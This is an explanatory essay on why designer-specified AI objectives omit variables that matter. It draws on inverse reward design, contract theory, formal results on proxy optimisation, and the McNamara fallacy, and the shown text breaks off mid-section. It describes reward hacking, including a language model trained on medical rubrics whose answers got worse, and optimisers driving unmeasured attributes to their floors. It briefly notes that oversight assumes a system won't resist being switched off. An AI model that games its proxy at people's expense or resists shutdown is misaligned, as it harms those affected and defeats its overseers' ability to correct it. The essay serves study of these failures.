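# Why designer-specified objectives leave out variables that later matter

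## What does it mean for an objective to leave something out?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the rule, function or metric that scores a system's behaviour, and developers build the system to score well on it. Examples include a click rate, a marking rubric, a list of rules, and the reward function in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earned reward. People write objectives, or choose the data from which software learns them, and they include only some of what they care about. The result is a proxy objective. The true objective is everything that the designer and the people affected care about, whether or not anyone has written it down. An omitted variable is something that affects the true objective but has no term in the proxy.

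Suppose a company wants a small wheeled robot to carry parcels along city pavements, and its designer decides to reward speed and intact parcels. She needs features, which are quantities the robot can compute, and weights, the numbers that say how much each feature counts. For one trip her objective might be:

reward = 10 × (1 if the parcel arrives intact, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (minutes taken)

On this scale an intact parcel is worth 20 minutes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form as r(ξ; w) = wᵀφ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory (one whole course of behaviour), φ(ξ) lists its feature values and w lists the weights. The formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The paper writes w̃ for the weights the designer chose and w* for the true ones, so an omission is a zero in w̃ where w* is nonzero. In a worse case, φ lacks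 the feature entirely because nobody built it. The paper's toy world, a grid of grass, dirt and lava, covers both cases. In some versions the robot has a ready-made lava indicator, and in others lava is only a pattern in the raw sensor readings. The parcel robot could likewise have a microphone that nobody connected to the reward, or no microphone at all.

Leaving a term out of an objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective that covers one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" over the others. If the parcel robot saves four seconds by driving through a flower bed, it gains about 0.03 points and loses none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that such omissions are harmful under certain conditions.

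Few designers expect their first formula to be right. They run the system, notice something they dislike, change the objective and run it again. Most of this revision happens in the training environment (the simulator, data or test situations in which the system learns), and some happens after the robot is deployed on real streets. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and asked authors how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had started from a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or revised the terms until the car drove acceptably.

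Repairing an omission requires revising the objective's terms, not just adjusting their weights. Language models can now run the reward design loop themselves, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, reports that later rounds mainly tune coefficients and rarely change the structure of the formula.

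### Wrong weights and bad measures

Some objectives name the right variable but give it the wrong weight, so the designer only has to change a number. If the parcel robot's customers would rather wait an hour than receive broken crockery, for example, the weight of 10 should be at least 30. The weights in published driving objectives can be far off. Knox and colleagues compared the reward for a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the reward for leaving the car parked, and seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the crash the higher reward. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would get a higher reward than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

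An objective can also weight a variable sensibly but measure it badly. If the robot judges whether a parcel is intact from a photo of the box on the doorstep, shattered glasses in an undented box count as a success. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a traffic example, in which a controller earns reward for high average velocity although the true aim is short commutes. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which kept the main road moving fast and left the car's passengers stuck.

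Correcting a weight or improving a measure doesn't help the pedestrians who have to jump out of the parcel robot's way, because the formula doesn't include pedestrians. Knox and colleagues check for missing attributes separately from weights. Their example is a car that is rewarded for progress, so it accelerates and jerks in ways that passengers hate. They also list eight things a driving objective ought to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. The official metrics they looked at, such as miles per collision, cover two of the eight.

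Omission is not sharply separate from other faults in an objective. Pan and colleagues sort their nine faulty rewards into wrong weights, different measures of the same concept, and restricted scope, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They have no separate class for omission. They put a pandemic reward that ignores political cost under "different measures", which is defensible if the concept is something as broad as a good response, but a better measure of infections still wouldn't account for political cost. The restricted-scope example also looks like an omission, since the reward has no term for congestion on local streets. Mathematically, leaving out a variable is the same as wrongly giving it a weight of zero. The two differ in practice because someone reading the formula can see a weight of 0.5 and ask whether it should be 0.7,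 but nothing in the formula prompts her to ask about a missing term.

### Three sources of omission

How does a variable that matters fail to get a term? Three test questions separate the main ways.

Sometimes people know that a variable matters but have no measure for it. Everyone on the parcel robot's team may agree that frightening people is bad and still have no feature that measures fright. Knowledge held by people other than the designer should count too. Knox and colleagues include pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators among the stakeholders of a self-driving car, and a blind resident may know things about pavement robots that no engineer does. Whether a measure exists also depends on who is judging. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one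 point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The simulator could compute that force, but a human or machine judge watching the video could hardly see it.

If a variable never changes during training, the designer can't tell from the robot's behaviour whether her objective needs to include it. If she tests her robot only in July, it never encounters ice, so it behaves the same whether or not its formula penalises driving on ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lava. Their imaginary designer tests in a world of grass and dirt, where a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it.

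*Had anyone thought of the situation at all?* Perhaps burglars start following the robot because parcels still on the step at nightfall show which houses are empty. This is an unforeseen contingency, a situation that was not among the possibilities anyone considered, so there was nothing to remind the designer of. Any such example is imperfect, since whoever writes it down has thought of it. An unforeseen contingency differs from a recall failure, in which the designer forgets something she already knows. If she left out the dropped kerbs that wheelchair users rely on, she would recognise the omission as soon as anyone reminded her. Experimenters have measured how often people make this kind of mistake.

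The questions overlap, and one variable can fall under several of them.

| Variable | Known, but without a measure? | Did it change in training? | Had anyone thought of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened pedestrians | Yes | No, the test yard was empty | Yes |
| Ice | No, sensors exist | No, testing took place in July | Yes |
| Parcels that reveal empty houses | No, nobody knew of it | No, the test yard had no houses | No |

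The robot's objective leaves out frightened pedestrians for two reasons. The robot has no sensor that detects them, and the designer tests it in an empty yard. If she adds a sensor that detects people flinching but keeps testing in the yard, it will read zero every day, and she may conclude that the problem is rare. If she moves the tests to a busy street without adding the sensor, people will jump aside all afternoon and the robot's score won't change, although an engineer walking behind it might notice. She needs both the street and the sensor, so it is worth asking all the questions even after one of them has turned up an answer.

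The answers also change over time. After the first burglary, the doorstep parcels are no longer unforeseen. The company knows about them but has no measure for them, which is an easier problem to solve.

### The comparison with contracts

Economists and lawyers studied this problem long before anyone built a reward function. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI system to a principal who hires an agent. Ideally the principal would write a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but in practice this is routinely impossible. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out conditions that matter. The parties presumably did not mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys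 the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Several of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to objectives. People fail to think of every circumstance, a limit economists call bounded rationality. They also decide that further thinking and drafting isn't worth the effort, so a designer may stop before she has worked out what her robot should do when it meets a marching band. Some terms are non-contractible, meaning no court could observe or verify them at reasonable cost. Similarly, some rewards can't be implemented with any known technique. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. Designers do the same when they release a first version and plan to revise the reward.

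Motives that come from bargaining apply less well to designers, who do not negotiate with their machines. A party to a contract, by contrast, may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would give away useful information.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that if information were complete and thinking and drafting took no effort or money, the gaps from ignorance, expense and unverifiable terms would all close, but people may still postpone a term they could write today. This distinction does not settle which omissions are mistakes. Failing to think of something is a mistake when a modest effort would have brought it to mind, as with the dropped kerbs, but it seems harsh to call overlooking the burglars a mistake. When nobody can implement a reward, the designer is constrained, but deploying the robot anyway is still her choice. Saving on thought is often sensible, but it requires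 the designer to estimate the value of finding things she has not looked for.

Postponement is the most defensible of the four, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* recommends something close to it: without a full description of what matters, incentives should adjust as the agent's behaviour and the world change. Postponement is reasonable as long as early harm is small and someone is in a position to notice it. That condition holds for ten robots that each have an attendant, but probably not once there are ten thousand robots and no attendants.

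Designers can also leave out a variable because it stayed constant throughout testing. This source of omission has no neat counterpart in the list from economics, because contracts do not go through a training environment.

From the parallel, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) likewise argues that a reward function for a complex environment is likely to be wrong whether people write it by hand or infer it from data. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible pair of input and output. These arguments rest on the size of the task, and nobody has counted how many objectives are complete. They are strong arguments that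 every objective for a complicated task will leave something out, but they don't show that any particular omission was bound to happen. The omission of dropped kerbs, for example, was avoidable.

Contracts and AI objectives differ in what happens once a gap appears. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take up an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and, after deployment, finds a vase in its path. A robot rewarded only for boxes drives into the vase. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, walks around it. Culture and the courts add implied terms to her written contract, so she expects to pay for the breakage, lose work, or feel ashamed if she breaks the vase. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes the same contrast between a legal system that handles under-specified instructions through implied authority and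 penalties, and an AI system that has only an incomplete objective. The difference is partly due to redundancy. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, likens contracts to radio signals with enough repetition for a listener to rebuild what was lost. The objective "10 × intact − 0.5 × minutes" has no such repetition, so nobody could work out from it that pedestrians had been left out.

Human agents also have interests of their own, which is why economists worry about incentives. In principle, a robot has only the goal its designer sets. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this difference shrinks in practice, because a system that pursues the written reward at the expense of the true one is already in conflict with its designer, even if it has no interests of its own. They propose building systems that can work out what a community would condemn. They advise against a fixed list of norms,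 because how the robot should treat the vase depends on whether the boxes hold urgent medical supplies or the vase is sacred. Eight years later, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) still finds few robust tools for interpreting the vague parts of an AI system's specification.

Agents built on language models have weakened the contrast, since they have learned from a lot of text about vases and how people judge those who break them. Researchers now measure how much of the gap these agents can fill. *NormGym* (2026) places an agent among others that follow an unstated norm. Claude Opus 5 completed its task 95.7% of the time, but both completed the task and followed the norm only 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 44.0% to 90.7% once the experimenters told it the norm, so it mostly had trouble discovering the norm. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), Sirdeshmukh and Wetter of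 the data company Labelbox tested 16 somewhat older models on requests with unstated requirements, such as "delete old documents" where some files have no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

In both tests, someone had already thought of each hidden requirement and found a way to score it, so neither test can show how a model handles a situation nobody has thought of. Having a model do the drafting does not obviously help either. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary English and could include any contingency they liked, but they too left some out.

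## Why does a missing variable do damage once the objective is optimised?

The parcel robot's objective has no term for birdsong, but that omission is probably harmless. A missing term does damage when the system can raise its score by letting the missing variable get worse. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A conference reviewer of the paper pointed out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already argued informally that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the others to extreme values.

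### A model with a shared budget

In the model, people value L attributes of the world, such as the variety of what they read. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The true objective is a utility U(s), which increases when any attribute increases and the others stay fixed. The designer can name only J < L of the attributes, and her proxy objective depends only on those J and increases with each. An attribute need not be a feature, since people can value things that no machine can compute.

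Each attribute has a minimum value. The attributes also draw on common resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. The system starts in a feasible state and changes the world gradually, moving towards the highest proxy score it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about its algorithm or its route.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the system settles in some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. Suppose the system has settled in a state where some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Because C increases with every attribute, lowering k slightly frees some of the budget, which the system can use to raise a named attribute j. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, since j went up and the proxy has no term for k. So the first state did not have the highest score, and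 the system would not have settled there.

This proof doesn't use U. The system drives k to its minimum however much people care about it. For the same reason, the theorem alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off, as the paper notes. People might gain more from j than they lose from k.

### The recommender example

The paper's example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: ad revenue (a), quality of engagement (b), diversity of content (c) and the well-being of the community (d). Utility is a + b + c + d. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so a² + b² + c² + d² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a + b as their proxy.

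Before optimisation the site shows posts in chronological or random order, so diversity and well-being start high. The table starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), which uses the whole budget, and sets every floor at 0. These values are illustrative, as is the assumption that the system raises a and b equally and lowers c and d equally.

| State (a, b, c, d) | Proxy, a + b | Utility, a + b + c + d |
|---|---|---|
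| (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| (6.78, 6.78, 2, 2) | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy is a good idea. Because the budget squares each attribute, raising an attribute uses more of the budget the higher it already is. At the start, giving up a little diversity therefore raises ad revenue by about 3.4 times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the gain in revenue equals the loss in diversity. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the gain is only a seventh of the loss, but the system still makes the trade because the proxy doesn't include diversity.

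Someone who watches only the proxy sees it more than triple without ever falling. Nothing unusual happens to it at 10, where utility peaks. A survey of users at the second row would reassure her, because it would find that they too were better off than before. Utility falls fastest later, as the proxy flattens out. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains about 0.14 while utility loses about 1.9. She may take the flattening to mean that the system has nearly finished and that running it further is harmless.

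Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the outcome for every possible pair of attributes, and utility eventually falls for every pair, so the fall doesn't depend on choosing a and b.

### How bad can it get?

In the table, utility can't end below 14.1 because diversity and well-being can't go below 0. Theorem 2 covers the case where an attribute can fall much further. It depends on a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the states that the budget allows and that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, a system that keeps going in any direction must eventually either exceed the budget or drop below that level.

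If the condition holds for every level of utility, then no incomplete proxy is safe. Fully optimising the proxy can bring utility down to any given level or lower, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this result.

The proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. Of the states that people would still find acceptable, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the system can give up a little more of an unmentioned attribute to gain a little more of a named one, which raises the proxy score above that of any acceptable state. A system that keeps optimising will therefore reach a state that people find unacceptable.

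Compactness tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less to people, or uses more of the budget, than the one before. In that case, trades that were worthwhile at first become harmful.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a critique of the model, gives a two-attribute example in which the omitted attribute can fall very low. The recommender can't illustrate this, because squaring makes an attribute of −3 use as much of the budget as one of 3. In Neth's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't go below 0, the system ends with happiness and utility both at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the system takes it there, happiness rises only to 4.32, and utility drops to −5.7. With a floor of −100, happiness is still about 4.32 and utility is about −95.7. The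 budget keeps happiness below 4.33, so lowering the floor further reduces utility with almost no gain in happiness.

Neth objects that Theorem 2 predicts harm only if the floor is low enough, which it may not be in a given case. He also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had run the system.

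Actual Balance is easier to apply to a real case than compactness, because it compares the possible outcomes with the present. The recommender narrowly satisfies it, since with well-being at 0, the highest value possible from the other three attributes is 17.3, slightly less than the 17.6 at the start. For the parcel robot, the question is whether any delivery speed could make up for pavements that pedestrians no longer dare to use.

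All these results depend heavily on their assumptions. One reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* thought its theorems could be restated as fairly simple intuitions and found the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem. The conference's meta-reviewer shared the concern about real settings but welcomed a paper that formalised "accepted lore". That seems fair. The theorems show which assumptions lead from a missing term to a bad outcome, so they also help to identify cases where the outcome isn't bad.

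### When omission is harmless

Omitting an attribute can be harmless when it doesn't share a resource with the attributes in the objective. Suppose the recommender had one budget for a and b and a separate one for c and d. Lowering well-being would then free nothing that could be used to raise revenue, so the system would have no reason to change it. For the same reason, the birds are safe from the parcel robot as long as it doesn't find a shorter route through their hedge.

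Sharing a resource is also harmless if the trade always favours people. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The system drives x to its floor, as Theorem 1 predicts, but each unit of x it gives up frees the budget for a unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility.

A floor that isn't very bad can also protect people, depending on where they start, because a neglected attribute that is already close to its worst can't fall much further. In the happiness and beauty example with a floor of 0, the system ends at a utility of 4.25 wherever it begins. This is worse for people who start at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better for people who start at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

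The damage also depends on how far the proxy is optimised. In the recommender table, utility peaks when the proxy reaches 71% of its maximum, and users are no worse off than at the start until it reaches 96%. An optimiser too weak to reach the peak only helps users. A designer can't work out either percentage from the proxy alone, because both depend on the attributes it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't help to find the peak, because they describe what happens in the long run, not how fast it happens.

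Statistical work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a budget. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between the goal and the measure as random. They prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often very large gaps occur (the tail of the gap's distribution). If they are common enough, the highest scores go mainly to cases that the measure gets badly wrong, and further optimisation can harm the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when the goal and the gap both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare.

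### The same pattern in a language model

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed something like the recommender's decline when they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They rewarded it for answers to medical questions that satisfied a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. A second model checked each answer against the rubric. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

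The judges also rated separate qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. In the sample of rubrics that the researchers classified, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Every sentence that the model adds for completeness makes the answer less concise and may introduce an error.

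The experiment doesn't test Theorem 1, because the neglected qualities fell without reaching a floor and the rubrics did give them a little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between rubric and decline as a correlation, and they trained only one model per setting. A less accurate checker made the decline in overall quality about twice as large, so part of the damage in such systems comes from bad checking. But quality still declined with the better checker, which agreed with the frontier models on about 92% of criteria.

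### Would a complete list be enough?

Naming all four attributes in the recommender's objective may not be enough to prevent the damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, a system runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The system can still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

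The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. By the theorem behind this example, every state on the frontier, however bad, maximises some objective that rises with every attribute. The recommender's frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), which is all ad revenue and has a utility of 10. An objective that includes every attribute but trades them off badly can therefore do worse than the designers' two-term proxy, which ends at a utility of 14.1.

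Moderately wrong weights do much less damage than leaving a variable out. If the designers name all four attributes but give diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the system settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0. At a tenth of the proper weight, utility settles at 15.5, which is worse than at the start. So a rough term for well-being is worth including, as long as its weight isn't far too low.

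Cross and colleagues prove only that disastrous objectives exist, and they say they don't know how likely training is to produce one. They advise limiting optimisation. A quantilizer does this by selecting from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always choosing the best one. This also helps against missing terms, because it may stop the system before the part of the curve where small gains in the proxy cause large losses of utility.

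### Holding everything else constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two fixes. The first is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that its objective leaves out. If diversity and well-being don't change, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, as long as the proxy weights the named attributes correctly.

In the recommender example, this rule prevents all harm but also all improvement. With c and d fixed at 6.78, only 8 of the budget's 100 units remain for a² + b², and a = b = 2 is already the best use of them. Reaching 20 requires giving up some diversity and well-being, which the rule forbids.

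It is also hard to tell a system to keep unchanged a large set of things that nobody has listed. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* gives the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the objective. Even if someone managed to give the instruction, the system would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The rule suits a world in which nothing changes unless the system changes it, but things on a city pavement also change on their own.

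### Changing the proxy at intervals

The second repair is to let the designer revise the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, she looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off. These are the most favourable conditions for revision, since she sees everything that has happened and the system accepts every change.

This alone guarantees nothing. Proposition 3 considers the worst case, a system that gains a tiny amount of an attribute named in its objective while destroying an enormous amount of one left out. The objective rewards this because the proxy rises. The only safe policy against such a system is to switch it off at once, which gives a total gain of zero.

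The paper therefore assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may reduce diversity only if doing so raises revenue. A parcel robot that crushes a flower bed isn't efficient in this sense if it could have gone around just as quickly.

For an efficient system, the designer can choose which attributes to name by their sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra cost of that increase. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. By Theorem 3, if the designer names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and gives them the same weights as in U, any efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system stays close to where it started. So a + b is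 the right proxy at the start.

Proposition 4 covers a sequence of such steps. If the system moves slowly enough to stay within the safe neighbourhood between checks, utility keeps rising until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. A recommender that draws equally on diversity and well-being reaches that point at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is at its maximum of 20. One that draws only on diversity reaches it at about (4.24, 4.24, 4.24, 6.78), where utility is 19.5 and is no longer guaranteed to rise.

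How soon the designer checks the system matters a great deal. Suppose it reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) before her first check. Diversity and well-being are now the most sensitive attributes, so she names those two instead. If her next check comes equally late, the system will have reached (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), and utility will be 14.1 again, even though she revised correctly both times.

The two repairs can be combined. In Proposition 5, the designer names the most and the least sensitive attribute at each check, and the system holds the others constant. In the example, she might first name revenue and diversity, which move from 2 and 6.78 to 5 and 5. She might then name engagement and well-being, which move in the same way, and utility reaches 20 after these two rounds. In general, the procedure converges on the best feasible state, but it has the requirements of both repairs.

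### What the designer has to know already

It is unclear how the designer would know the sensitivities, since they depend on the true utility function and on how the attributes trade off against each other. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* objected that a designer who knew the true utility function could use it as the objective. Neth makes the related objection that the designer must be able to measure every attribute, because the procedure may require any of them at some point, yet the main reason for using a proxy was that attributes are hard to measure.

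The objection has a partial answer. The procedure is useful when a designer knows everything that matters but can only build two terms into the objective at a time, because it chooses the right two for each round. The recommender's designers have a different problem. They left out well-being because it was extremely hard to measure, and the procedure requires them to add it once revenue and engagement have risen past 5.

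The procedure also doesn't help a designer who has never thought of well-being. Suppose she can include three terms and chooses revenue, engagement and diversity, believing that they make her objective complete. The system settles at (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), where her own score has risen from 10.8 to 17.3 and her three attributes are perfectly balanced. However often she checks, she finds no reason in their sensitivities to change anything. True utility is also 17.3, which is slightly lower than at the start, whereas a designer who knows about all four attributes can reach 20 with only two terms.

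Neth suggests a less demanding policy for people who can't measure everything. They run the system on the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. He doesn't claim that this policy finds the best state or even improves on the starting one, since a bad proxy can do harm immediately. The policy also assumes that the system won't stop people from switching it off. But people only need to be able to tell whether life on the site is getting better or worse, which they may be able to do before they can name the missing variable.

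## Why do designers leave out what is hard to measure?

The recommender's designers knew about well-being but left it out because the company could see its ad revenue in its accounts every evening, while nothing on the site measured well-being. People had described the same neglect of hard-to-measure variables in business and war long before recommenders existed.

### The McNamara fallacy

The marketing researcher Daniel Yankelovich described in four steps how people come to disregard what is hard to measure. First, they measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Then they ignore what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that it isn't important, and finally that it doesn't exist, a step Yankelovich called suicide. He named the fallacy after Robert McNamara, who brought statistical control to Ford before serving as US Secretary of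 Defense from 1961 to 1968. *Leadership lessons untold*, a history of McNamara's later years at the World Bank, notes that his critics remember him for "management by numbers".

Yankelovich used the passage in *The New Odds*, a talk to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971, although some later writers date it to 1972 and to a business study called *Corporate Priorities*. The library record of another talk, Zornow (1971), *The Meaning of Marketing*, gives the same club and date as *The New Odds*. It is less clear what Yankelovich had in mind. Most people now connect the fallacy with Vietnam, but a reader commenting on the newsletter sketchplanations says that Yankelovich took the name from working with Ford while McNamara was there. This is weak evidence, although an example from Ford would have suited an audience of sales executives.

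Vietnam became the standard example because of the body count. The United States wasn't trying to conquer North Vietnam, so it couldn't measure progress by territory. Its generals hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and they made the number of enemy dead their main measure of success. The actual aim was a South Vietnamese government that could survive, which depended partly on what villagers thought of it. In 1962 an Air Force general, Edward Lansdale, reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it, remarking sarcastically that he couldn't measure it. If the story is true, both men knew about the variable, and McNamara left it off the list only because nobody had a number for it.

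The count was also a bad measure of enemy deaths. In a 1970 army study, young officers said that superiors gave them quotas and sent them out to recount until they had enough bodies. In free-fire zones, troops recorded everyone they killed as an enemy. During Operation Speedy Express, the army reported more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, and an army inspector general estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the casualties were civilians. In a survey of 173 generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% thought that units had inflated their counts. Listing a dead farmer as a guerrilla raised the count, but killing him presumably turned his village against the government, and the count left out that loss of support.

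An honest body count would not have solved the problem. The official American total for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 enemy dead, which Defense Department officials thought they should cut by 30%. Vietnam's defence ministry later reported 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, about a third of them from causes other than combat, and at least 300,000 more soldiers remain missing. These figures cover different years, so comparing them doesn't show how much the Americans exaggerated. But the United States lost the war even though, by any of these counts, the enemy lost several hundred thousand soldiers.

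Designers also have good reasons to quantify. Yankelovich himself said that people had "justly celebrated" the strengths of McNamara's method. *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) credits metrics with making evaluation possible and with improvements in business, medicine and education. A manager who gives up counting has to rely on impressions, which also leave things out and are harder for other people to check. The tally of 748 weapons, which is some of the best evidence against the body count, also came from counting.

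Sometimes imperfect data is all that is available. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a practitioner's article on clearing mines and booby traps, repeats Yankelovich's steps but still argues that clearance teams should record whatever they can, because they don't understand the threat without those records. *Intravascular oxygen sensors with novel applications for bedside respiratory monitoring* even attributes to McNamara the advice to find ways to measure what is important, though he may not have been the first to give it. The article follows that advice by describing sensors that let doctors measure things they used to guess at.

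On this view, Yankelovich's first step is harmless, and problems begin when people forget what they left out. A designer who writes "10 × intact − 0.5 × minutes" has taken only the first step as long as she remembers that the formula doesn't account for frightened pedestrians.

### What happens when the designer makes no mistake

Yankelovich described an error of thinking, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that the unmeasured part of a job causes trouble even for an employer who never forgets about it. Their main example is a teacher whose school wants her to teach both basic skills and higher-order thinking but tests only basic skills. Supporters of performance pay expect a bonus for test results to make her work harder, while opponents expect her to stop teaching whatever isn't on the test.

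In the model, the teacher spends t₁ hours teaching basic skills and t₂ hours teaching thinking. She is paid a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each hour's worth of basic skills reflected in the results. Her time and attention have a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and she adds hours to each task until the pay for one more hour equals its cost to her. Teaching thinking earns no bonus, so she stops adding hours to it once another would be unpleasant.

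The size of the best bonus depends on whether the two tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more hour on each task is worth to the school. C₁₂ is how much an hour on one task adds to the cost of a further hour on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding increases within each task. In the denominator, σ² is the variance of the random error in the test results, and r is how strongly the teacher dislikes risk.

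Suppose the teacher's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂). The last term means she enjoys teaching up to a point, so she does some even without a bonus. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1, and C₁₂ is ½. An hour on basic skills is worth 2 to the school.

| Bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking | Value to school if an hour on thinking is worth 2 | If it is worth 4 | If it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
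| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

The measured result doubles from the top row to the bottom, no matter how much thinking is worth. For every two hours the bonus adds to basic skills, the teacher spends one hour less on thinking, because she has less energy left for it. The longer hours also tire her, and the school has to pay her more to make up for that.

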